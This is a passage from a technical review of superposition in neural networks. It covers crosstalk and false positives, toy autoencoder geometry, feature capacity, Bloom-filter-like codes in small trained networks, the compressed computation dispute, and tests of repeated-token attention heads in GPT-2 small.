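After rounding, a false positive looks the same as a real feature, and it adds crosstalk of its own. With 2,000 dimensions, the first layer produces only 0.03 false positives per input, but about three quarters of inputs would still pick up at least one within 50 layers. Each additional active feature nearly doubles the rate of new errors. Getting 99% of inputs through 50 layers without a false positive would take about 2,770 dimensions, only about 28% more than the 2,160 needed for a single layer.

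The effect of a false positive also depends on what the next layer computes. An OR passes it on, while an AND does so only if its other input is active. In the running example, a randomly chosen other input is active in about one in 5,000 cases. A formula based only on d, m and k cannot predict how errors spread through a real network, because it leaves out how the next layer combines features.

Rounding also requires features with only two permitted values. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a layer can still set small readings to zero, but it cannot distinguish a true 0.6 from 0.5 plus 0.1 of crosstalk. Adler and Shavit list the restriction to Boolean features as a limitation of their results, as do Hänni and colleagues.

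In experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on the smallest version of GPT-2, small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output. Hänni and colleagues cite this as evidence, though only weak evidence, that language models have a mechanism for correcting errors.

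## What small trained autoencoders do

Hänni and colleagues, like Adler and Shavit, designed their networks' weights, and most of the earlier bounds assume random directions. Training may produce neither those designs nor random directions, so researchers train small networks on artificial features to see what it does produce. In these experiments they know every feature's value and can compute every overlap from the weights.

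### The autoencoder and its data

The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues compresses m features into d activations and rebuilds them in one step:

y = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀy + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the d × m matrix W is the vector wᵢ, which points in feature i's direction. Training sets its length as well as its direction. To reconstruct feature i, the decoder takes the dot product of the hidden vector with wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU.

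The features are independent. Each is active with probability p and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i. The experimenters can therefore vary how rare the features are and how much each one matters.

In one experiment, five features of different importance had to fit into two dimensions. When all features were always active (activation probability p = 1), the two most important ones got a dimension each and the model dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, the model represented the four most important features as two perpendicular pairs, each made of two opposite directions. At p = 0.1, it represented all five as a pentagon. Models with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions went through similar stages. The less important features began sharing dimensions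 first, and the most important ones last. Without the ReLU, a model with d dimensions kept only the d most important features, however rarely they were active. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

The loss on an input with a single active feature shows why the ReLU matters. If feature i has the value 1 and all others are zero, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩ + bⱼ)²

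The sum is the error from crosstalk on inactive features. With zero biases, a negative overlap adds no error because the ReLU removes it, whereas in a linear model every overlap adds its square. As features become rarer, a larger share of non-empty inputs have only one active feature, and negative overlaps add less error.

With two features in one dimension, we can calculate when storing both gives a lower loss than storing only the more important one. Suppose the features have importances 1 and I, with I at most 1, each is active with probability p, and there are no biases. Dropping the less important feature gives an average loss of Ip/3. Storing the two in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, and gives an average loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Storing both is better when p is below 2I/(1 + I), which is 0.18 for I = 0.1. At that threshold, the best solution jumps from one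 arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues observed such jumps in trained models too. Tom McGrath solved the bias-free case exactly and found another solution when both features are common and important, in which they point the same way and the model stores roughly their sum.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

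Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, overlaps lower the value, and a dropped feature has capacity 0. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature i and its linear reading. Shi and colleagues point out that Elhage and colleagues' "feature dimensionality" is the same quantity.

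The capacities add up to at most d. To prove this, let G = WᵀW, and let gᵢ be its i-th column, so that Cᵢ = Gᵢᵢ²/‖gᵢ‖². The columns of G span a space of dimension at most d. Let P be the projection onto that space, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since gᵢ lies in the space,

Gᵢᵢ = ⟨eᵢ, gᵢ⟩ = ⟨Peᵢ, gᵢ⟩ ≤ ‖Peᵢ‖ · ‖gᵢ‖

Squaring and dividing by ‖gᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ ≤ ‖Peᵢ‖² = Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, so the capacities add up to at most d.

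For a pair of opposite unit vectors, the capacity of each feature is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two. The squared overlaps, including the feature's overlap of 1 with itself, add up to 2.5, so its capacity is 2/5. The capacities of the five features add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

| Shape | Features and dimensions | Overlaps | Capacity of each feature |
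|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

Elhage and colleagues found all four shapes when they trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The capacities clustered at these fractions and also at 3/8, the value for a square antiprism (eight points in three dimensions). Features in different shapes were often perpendicular, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Over a wide range of sparsity, the average capacity stayed at half a dimension per feature, the value for pairs.

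The shapes become distorted when the features differ. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature rarer moved the others towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the rest, the best solution left it out and arranged the other four features in two pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

### The fourth-moment condition for sharing

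Scherlis and colleagues derived an exact condition for sharing in a different model, which computes one number instead of rebuilding its input. The target is Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network's output is ‖Wx‖² plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ = E[xᵢ⁴]. With nᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² and the best bias, the expected squared error is

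(κ − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)

The second sum is the cost of crosstalk, and it depends on the overlaps only through the capacities. If each nᵢ takes its best value, a little more capacity for feature i lowers the error at the rate

2 · [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If κ is above 3, this rate falls as Cᵢ grows, so it can be better to divide a dimension among several features. If κ is below 3, the rate rises, and the best solution gives each feature either a whole dimension or none. The threshold of 3 is the fourth moment of a normal distribution.

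Rare features have a high fourth moment because they need large values when active to keep a variance of 1. If an active feature is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, κ is 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible once p falls below 0.6. Features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ depends on the number of dimensions and on the other features. More important features get their own dimension, and less important ones are dropped. At p = 1/5,000, as in the running example, the upper importance limit for sharing is about 4,500 times the lower limit.

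The threshold of 3 does not apply directly to the autoencoder, because its features are never negative and so don't have mean zero. Scherlis and colleagues compared the two models in experiments with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) activations. In their own model, a feature's capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as it became more important, provided the features were rare enough. In the autoencoder, capacity stayed near 1/2 over a large region. With six features in three dimensions, some features shared a dimension even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

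They explain the difference by how features divide into blocks. The capacities add up to exactly d only if the features form blocks in perpendicular subspaces and the vectors in each block are evenly spread. Their model produces one large block, where capacity can be divided freely, but the division fixes the relative lengths of the vectors. The autoencoder produces many small blocks, and the vector lengths can vary independently from block to block.

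### Close to the overlap floor, far from sparse recovery

For unit-length directions, the squared overlaps of feature i with all other features add up to 1/Cᵢ − 1. The limit on total capacity therefore implies the earlier overlap floor of m(m − d)/d, which an arrangement reaches if every feature has capacity d/m. A pentagon reaches this floor with a total of 7.5, and the pair, triangle and tetrahedron reach it in their own dimensions. Mixtures come close, such as a triangle and a perpendicular pair, which put five features into three dimensions with a total of 3.5, compared with a floor of 3.33.

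The trained models can thus have nearly the smallest possible total overlap while some single overlaps are as large in size as possible, since the two members of a pair overlap by −1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some learned weights instead resemble arrangements in which all overlaps have the same size, which makes the largest overlap as small as possible.

A one-step ReLU decoder works well when features are stored as pairs of opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 dimensions hold 2,000 features this way, with the pairs perpendicular to one another, and 20 random features are active with value 1. On about one input in eleven, both members of some pair are active and cancel, which gives an average of 0.19 false negatives per input. There are no false positives, and every reading outside the cancelled pairs is exact. With random directions and a threshold of 0.5, a normal approximation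 gives 0.4 false positives per input, and a typical reading is off by 0.14.

The same arrangement is poor by the standard of sparse recovery. If the 2,000 directions were random and the values nonnegative, basis pursuit could recover almost any set of 560 active features from 1,000 activations. With pairs, recovery is not guaranteed even for two active features, because they may cancel. Such collisions are rare and hardly affect the average loss, so training puts little pressure against them.

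Geometry probably explains why pairs persist over such a wide range of sparsity. In a d-dimensional space, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlaps, and d perpendicular pairs of opposite directions reach that limit. If a model represents more than 2d features, some will have positive crosstalk, which a ReLU alone does not remove.

### What a negative bias costs

A negative bias can remove positive crosstalk, but it also lowers the readings of active features. Longer vectors partly make up for this. The table shows the effect for the pentagon, which is simple enough to calculate. It is for the case where one feature is active with a random value between 0 and 1, and all five vectors have the same length. The error is the average squared error summed over all five outputs.

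| Bias | Squared length | Reading of a feature at 1 | Reading of a feature at 0.5 | False reading on each neighbour of a feature at 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.064 |
| −0.27 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| −0.45 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.032 |

Without a bias, every active feature causes false readings on its two neighbours. A bias of −0.45 removes these readings completely but also erases any feature weaker than 0.31. The bias in the middle row is close to the best compromise. It leaves some crosstalk on the neighbours and erases only features below 0.2. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained also had slightly negative biases and vectors longer than 1.

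The shrinkage does much less harm if all active features have the value 1, because a single rescaling can restore them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use this in their theorem for random sets, where the bias is about −0.5 and the decoder doubles the ReLU's output. A feature with value 0.5 would be lost, because the bias would reduce it to about zero before the doubling.

No bias can correct every combination of active features. If two pentagon features that are not neighbours are both active at 1, each has a reading of only 0.19 before any bias, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The activation vector is the same as if the middle feature alone were active at 0.62. This happens for five of the ten possible pairs.

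### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained models on features that were always active together but had independent values. The models made these features perpendicular when there were enough dimensions. With two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between groups. When only one group is active, its features barely interfere with one another, whereas random directions would give crosstalk with a standard deviation of about 0.95. Features that were never active together ended up in opposite directions, where their overlap does no harm.

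When there were too few dimensions, features that occurred together pointed in similar directions or merged. Three such pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair next to each other, when p was below about 0.05. As p rose, each pair in turn merged into a single direction.

Prieto and colleagues explained why the crosstalk between such features can be useful. In a linear autoencoder, the best WᵀW is a projection onto the d directions in which the feature values vary most, their principal components. Suppose the values, measured from their averages, vary in only d directions. The reconstruction is then exact, so

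crosstalk on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

The crosstalk supplies exactly the part of the signal that the short vector wᵢ leaves out. For example, two features that always have the same value can share one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. Each reading is then x₁/2 + x₂/2, which is correct because x₁ = x₂, and half of it is crosstalk. The squared lengths in such a solution add up to d, whereas filtering out crosstalk with a ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours useful crosstalk.

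One test used 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear one did. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 directions can avoid positive overlaps. With 12 dimensions, the features became perpendicular.

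### The bag-of-words experiment

To get features with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words such as prepositions. Each input represented 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appeared and a 0 for each that didn't. They trained the same autoencoder as before on about 1.6 million of these inputs, giving all words equal importance.

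With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and personal names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. Even words that the model reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, lay in sensible clusters, so a feature's place in a sensible cluster does not show that a network stores it accurately.

In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay in a circle in calendar order. Neighbouring months often occur in the same passage, and the circle also appears in the principal components of the word data. No two months were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still reconstructed them with an R² of 0.98. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. "Christmas", the earlier example of helpful crosstalk, gave a reading of only about 0.2 when it appeared alone.

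"Beatles" and the band members' surnames depended even more on context. Their R² was above 0.5 on unseen text, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives in similar passages without the word.

Both mechanisms therefore operate in the same model. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough to reach an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach it. A small transformer trained to track which words had appeared so far also developed clusters and arranged the months in a circle.

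A circle or map in a network's activations does not always come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using data in which no cities were correlated. A linear probe still recovered the positions of cities it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98, because the network had learned coordinates as features.

### Which formulas correlated features undermine

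Estimating the crosstalk variance as k/d assumes that overlaps are random and unrelated to which features are active together. In the word model, overlaps and activity are closely related, so the average crosstalk on a feature depends on the context and on whether the feature itself is active.

Suppose the running example is changed slightly so that one feature has overlaps of +0.1 with ten related features. These add only 0.1 to its total squared overlap of about 100, so no overall measure of overlap would reveal them. But if six of the ten are active and the feature is not, they add 0.6 to its reading, which is enough for a false positive at a threshold of 0.5. The normal estimate gives a false-positive rate of 2 in 10,000 in every context. If the feature is active, the same crosstalk makes a false negative less likely.

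Every formula that assumes random directions or independent activity is therefore unreliable for trained networks. These include the normal estimate, the fixed-set bounds of Vompa and of Thomas and colleagues, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' limit of order d/log m, and the Bloom filter formula. The overlap floor still holds for any unit-length directions, but the conclusion that no arrangement could lower the average crosstalk variance by more than 1% no longer holds because it required independent features.

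Even the number of active features can be a misleading predictor of interference. When Prieto and colleagues built each input from a longer passage, more words were active, but fewer principal components explained 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce a larger share of the autoencoder's output. A formula based only on k and d would have predicted more harmful crosstalk.

Uniform guarantees still hold, but they require nearly k² dimensions, which may be far more than a network needs if most sets of active features never occur. Prieto and colleagues have not worked out in general when useful crosstalk or filtering dominates, so there is no corrected version of k/d.

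## Small trained networks that learn hash-like codes

Prieto and colleagues' word model placed related words close together. Training can instead produce an arrangement closer to a hash table when the features are random and the network has to compute something from them. In this arrangement, each feature activates its own small, irregular set of neurons, and one such network behaves much like a Bloom filter.

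### A network that behaves like a Bloom filter

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Often only a few tokens are plausible. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) studies how a narrow layer can single them out. The network's input is the sum of the vectors of k random tokens, each multiplied by a random positive number. The vocabulary is much larger than the layer's width. The network has to give each of the k tokens probability 1/k and all others zero, regardless of the random numbers. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

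In the mechanism Gibson proposes, each token has a code, a random set of h out of d positions. The token's vector is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so the input at each position is the sum of the weights of the given tokens whose codes include it. The hidden layer then caps these sums. With a cap of 1, the neuron for a position with sum s computes the excess, ReLU(s − 1), and the layer subtracts it from s. If every weight is at least 1, the result is 1 at each position in the union of the given tokens' codes and 0 elsewhere, like the bits of a Bloom filter. A token's logit grows with the number of its positions in the union, so it is highest when the union covers its whole code.

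In an example with seven positions, each token's code uses three of them. The input contains token A with weight 1 and token B with weight 3, and the totals at positions 1 to 7 are 1, 4, 0, 3, 1, 0 and 3.

| Token | Code | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (given) | 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B (given) | 2, 4, 7 | 10 | 3 |
| C (absent) | 2, 4, 6 | 7 | 2 |
| D (absent) | 1, 4, 7 | 7 | 3 |

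Without the cap, the absent tokens C and D both score higher than A. With the cap, A and B tie at the maximum score and C scores one lower. D also reaches the maximum, a false positive, because A and B together cover its code. The softmax therefore gives A, B and D the same probability.

The trained network showed the same pattern. Gibson trained it on a fresh random set of tokens for every example, and on most test inputs it divided nearly all the probability evenly among the given tokens. On rare inputs, an extra token received about as much probability as each given token, which lowers the total for the correct tokens to about k/(k + 1). In the case Gibson examined, the codes of the given tokens completely covered the extra token's code. Tokens with one uncovered position received much smaller probabilities, all similar to one another. The mechanism predicts this too, because if each uncovered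 position lowers the logit by g, a token with one uncovered position gets e^(−g) times the probability of a fully covered token.

The text copies of the post are missing its formulas and numbers, including the vocabulary size, the layer's width, k and the number of false positives, so the observed rate cannot be compared with the Bloom formula. The comparison would be simple with these values and the average code length. The formula also predicts how many near misses to expect. In the running example, there are about 35 tokens with one gap for every false positive. Gibson leaves open how the density of the learned codes compares with the best density for a Bloom filter.

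False positives should also be more common when the given tokens' codes overlap little, because the union is then larger. In the running example, a union that fills 52% of the positions instead of the average 50.3% triples the false-positive rate. Gibson points out that this reverses the usual intuition about interference. Overlap between the active codes helps within a single input, although codes still need to differ across the whole vocabulary.

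### How strong the evidence is

The weights provide evidence beyond the network's behaviour. The weights from tokens to hidden neurons fall into two separate groups, and the positive group defines the codes. The weights from hidden neurons to logits also form two groups, and the negative ones are exactly where the codes predict. The capping mechanism needs this match because each neuron has to subtract the excess from the tokens that use its position. Gibson also found that activations within the union varied widely before the hidden layer, depending on the tokens' weights and on how many codes overlapped, but lay in a fairly narrow range after it.

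Some of the network's accuracy remains unexplained. The positive weights vary in size, whereas the proposed construction uses a single value, and the probabilities are closer to equal than Gibson's account of the weights implies. Gibson is satisfied that the network implements a Bloom filter but has not proved it, and says there is no evidence that language models use one.

The task probably also favoured this solution. The token sets were uniformly random, so the network lost nothing by using codes unrelated to meaning, whereas the plausible next tokens in a text tend to be related. The use of equal probabilities seems to matter less, because a network that Gibson trained to give the tokens unequal probabilities learned an identical hidden layer.

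### What the cap gains and what it costs

Capping changes how fast errors fall as the layer gets wider. Suppose the output for an absent feature should be 0, with an average squared error of at most 0.001. With k = 20 and random directions, an uncapped linear readout has an average squared error of k/d, so it needs 20,000 dimensions. A Bloom filter's answer is either right or off by 1, so its average squared error is its false-positive rate, which reaches 0.001 at about 290 positions. Halving the allowed error doubles the dimensions the linear readout needs but adds only about 29 positions to the Bloom filter. Gibson also contrasts small errors on every input with large errors on a few.

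The cap accounts for only part of this gain. When the union fills half of the positions, it covers about half of a typical absent token's code, so the token's score is still about half the maximum. The softmax then turns a gap of several logits into a probability near zero, and does so for every token in the vocabulary. In the middle of a network, the equivalent step would be a threshold for every feature, but a layer has too few neurons for that. The mechanism is therefore more plausible at a model's output than in its earlier layers. It also doesn't reduce the number of positions needed for a uniform guarantee, since superimposed codes need nearly k² positions too.

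The cap's main drawback is that it discards the features' values. In the table, A and B have the same final score although B's weight is three times as large. This is fine for a task that doesn't use the weights, but a later layer could not recover them. A token with a weight far below the cap would only partly fill its positions and might not rank among the given tokens.

### The dispute over compressed computation

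Some tasks require a network to output numbers that depend on the features' values. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, a task they called compressed computation. The network's loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. They took this as evidence that the network computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

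In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found another explanation. The model represented its 100 inputs by random, slightly overlapping directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried the inputs and their overlaps to the output, so the hidden layer was in effect fitting ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M slightly mixes the features. The layer could lower the loss by fitting part of the linear term Mx, without computing more ReLUs.

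Several tests supported this explanation. Shi and colleagues report that the advantage disappeared when M was zero, even in a model trained first with mixing and then without it. As the mixing grew stronger, the advantage rose to a peak and then fell. The neurons' directions were concentrated in the subspace of M's 50 largest eigenvalues. These were single training runs without error bars. A hand-built model reproduced the general pattern but not the full loss, and Bhagat and colleagues did not manage to fully reverse-engineer the trained network.

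Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, and active features took random values between −1 and 1. Under squared error, the network still computed half of the functions and ignored the others. But when they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also gave even performance across the functions. Heimersheim is an author of all three studies, so the dispute was partly one researcher revising an earlier conclusion.

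### Why squared error does not reward sharing

In a 2026 post, Linda and Phil compared the squared error of several ways to store m features in d neurons when one feature is active at a time and the readout is linear. Giving d of the features one neuron each and dropping the rest produced the same error as using evenly spread directions, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They suspected that every arrangement that uses all the neurons would produce this error.

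This holds because the best linear readout for any such arrangement makes the map from features to readings a projection P onto a d-dimensional subspace. The squared error, summed over the m possible inputs, is the sum of the squared entries of I − P, which equals m − d whichever subspace P projects onto.

The fourth power breaks the tie. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the average squared error per input is 0.5 in both of the following cases:

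- If the network drops half of the features, half of the inputs have an error of 1 and the others have none. The average fourth power is also 0.5.
- If it spreads all features evenly, the active one reads 0.5, and each of the other 99 readings is off by about 0.05. The fourth powers add up to only about 0.06.

Scaling up the readings lowers the fourth-power loss further, until the active feature reads about 0.8. Scaling beyond that increases the loss from crosstalk by more than it reduces the loss from the active feature.

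The autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues did share dimensions under squared error, but their outputs passed through a ReLU, whereas the outputs in compressed computation are linear. Borobia and colleagues found that the choice of loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks trained on another task. Under the fourth-power loss, average crosstalk with the best linear readout was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum. Under squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum, and the readout was no longer guaranteed to work with more than one active feature.

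### The codes learned under the fourth-power loss

The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also learned a binary code. Each feature has large positive input weights, averaging 0.34, on 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and weights of about −0.02 on the others. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. A feature with a positive value activates the neurons in its code in proportion to that value. A negative value pushes them below zero, where the ReLU returns 0, as the task requires. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard linear approximation to an inverse.

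To test the code, they moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. The second feature then had the strongest output in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from a list of codes and three numbers: the weight for neurons in a code, the weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the output. The table shows the loss of these rebuilt networks relative to that of the trained network.

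| Network | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Its own codes, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codes, neurons used equally, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random codes, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Designed codes, neurons used equally, overlaps not reduced | 1.67 |
| Random codes, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |
| Half of the functions computed exactly, the rest ignored | about 28 |

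The fourth power exaggerates these differences. A loss of 1.90 corresponds to errors only about 17% larger overall, and a loss of 28 to errors about 2.3 times as large. Random codes therefore come fairly close to the trained ones on this task, which gives some support to formulas that assume random codes. But the features here were independent, as the tokens were in Gibson's task.

The network's codes resemble a Bloom filter's, but its readout has no cap because it has to preserve each feature's value. Crosstalk therefore also reaches the output. The network reduces this crosstalk by scaling down its outputs, so a feature active on its own is read out at about 0.81 of its true value, close to the compromise in the linear example. The codes are also much shorter than a Bloom filter's would be. Inputs have on average one active feature with a positive value, and a Bloom filter storing one item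 in 50 bits works best with a code of about 35 positions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their network is probably an example of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed for computing with packed features. The match is loose, because those constructions compute ANDs of Boolean features, and the deeper ones add error-correcting layers. In the trained network, neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights. This accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the large weights, and the rest has no known explanation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that Gibson's network is also partly unexplained and that both networks outperform designed alternatives.

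Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons is also far below the limit of order d²/log d that Adler and Shavit derived for families of logical tasks. For 50 neurons, that limit would be about 640 if the constant were 1. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors fairly evenly, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

### Codes in networks trained on logic

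Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for codes in networks trained on Boolean formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs. Shi and colleagues report that the trained two-layer networks contained patterns like the output codewords in Adler and Shavit's hand-built networks, visible in the signs of the weights alone. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025), a plain-language account, compares the method to reading a circuit's wiring diagram instead of measuring its voltages. Like the results on compressed computation, these show that training can find such codes, but only for small networks and simple tasks.

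Training can also find a shortcut that needs no code. The post *Computation in Superposition* describes a network that has to recognise eight famous athletes by first and last name. The hand-built solution uses six neurons and assigns each athlete to three of them. A neuron fires when both names belong to athletes assigned to it. The network accepts a name only if three neurons fire, so it rejects "Peyton Ruth", a mixture of Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth, which activates only two. The same design would need 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

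A trained network with six neurons only partly used this method. Some of its neurons instead gave each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, so that correct pairs summed to zero and mismatched pairs did not. Two neurons are enough to detect a nonzero sum for any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a first or last name and the numbers are precise enough. But adding the numbers shows only whether a name is on the list, while the code also preserves which athlete it is. Networks may therefore be more likely to learn codes when later steps need to know which features are active.

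## Tests of the false-positive formula in language models

Gibson's network learned something like a Bloom filter on a task suited to one. Two studies from 2026 applied the same theory to language models, one to tokens in a context and the other to facts stored in weights, so neither tests the formula for features active on an input.

### Attention heads that detect repeated tokens

A transformer compares tokens through its attention heads. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. It takes the inner product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with 64-dimensional queries and keys.

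Some attention heads attend mostly to earlier copies of the current token. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two in GPT-2 small while tracing how the model picks "Mary" to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They wanted to check whether the weights of these heads act as a "collision detector" for identical tokens, but ran out of time.

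Balogh (2026) proposed in *The Anxiety of Influence* that some attention heads work like Bloom filters, storing the set of tokens seen so far. In 100 sentences with a repeated word, four heads of GPT-2 small gave the first occurrence at least 51 times as much attention as they gave to earlier positions when nothing was repeated. The next-highest ratio for any head was 2.7. The four heads are L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0 (layer and head, counting from 0).

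A Bloom filter makes more false positives as it fills up. To test for this, Balogh built sequences of 200 tokens. Each had a prefix with 5 to 180 unique tokens, five probe tokens that had not appeared before, and padding in the remaining positions. A probe counted as a false positive if its attention to the prefix exceeded 0.1.

| Head | 5 unique tokens | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
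| L1H11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L0H1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| L0H5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| L3H0 and ordinary heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balogh fitted the Bloom filter formula to the false-positive rates for L1H11 and obtained about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions, with an R² of 1.0. The rates for L0H1 and L0H5 stayed at or below 4%. A 64-bit Bloom filter, with one bit for each dimension of the head, would have a false-positive rate of about 94% after storing 180 tokens, even with one hash function, the best whole number.

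### How much the fit can show

Three of the five rates for L1H11 are 100%, and the formula reaches that value for any small filter. Only the other two rates are informative, and the formula has two adjustable numbers, d and h. These can be chosen so that the formula passes exactly through any two rates that rise between 0 and 100%, so an R² of 1.0 was almost certain.

The fitted number of hash functions has no literal meaning either, since it is below one and a filter needs at least one. Setting h = 1 and d = 5 gives 63.2% and 98.2%. All the rates in the table are multiples of 1/150, which suggests 150 probes per setting. If so, these values match the observed ones within sampling error. But with one hash function the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−k/d), which means that each token in the context has the same independent chance, here 18%, of colliding with the probe. A system that stored every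 token in full and compared them loosely with the probe would produce the same curve.

L3H0 shows that a head can fit the formula well without acting as a Bloom filter. In an earlier version of the experiment, longer sequences also had more unique tokens. The formula fitted L3H0 with an R² of 0.99, giving estimates of 59 bits and 2.16 hash functions, and the capacity looked plausible for a head with 64 dimensions. It also fitted better than logistic, power-law and linear curves, and better than a model of attention diluted over more tokens. Once Balogh fixed the sequence length, L3H0 had a false-positive rate of 100% even with five unique tokens, as ordinary heads did. Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends to the prefix in general.

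The new design fixes the length, but the prefix still grows from 2.5% to 90% of the positions as unique tokens replace padding. Even a head that spread its attention evenly over all 200 positions would cross the threshold of 0.1 once the prefix had more than 20 tokens. Ordinary heads also score 100%, so that rate does not necessarily mean that a filter is full.

Balogh also used different thresholds for the two kinds of error. A repeated token counted as a miss only if its first occurrence received less than 0.01 of the attention, while a false positive required more than 0.1. A Bloom filter gives one yes-or-no answer, so a fair test of "no false negatives" would use the same threshold for both.

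Several heads could act as the hash functions of one larger filter. The errors of the four heads tested were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.13, and all four gave a false positive on only 1 of 600 probes. Most of this accuracy came from L0H1 and L0H5, which rarely make errors individually.

### Attention has no fixed-size memory

The Bloom formula assumes a fixed number of bits, but attention stores a separate key for every token, so its memory grows with the text. After 180 tokens, a head in GPT-2 small has 180 keys of 64 numbers each, or 11,520 numbers. The counting argument for filters shows that a 4% false-positive rate on 180 tokens with no misses requires at least 840 bits, which the keys can easily hold. L0H1 and L0H5 therefore do not beat this limit. The comparison with a 64-bit filter is wrong because it uses the size of one key instead of the size of the whole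 memory.

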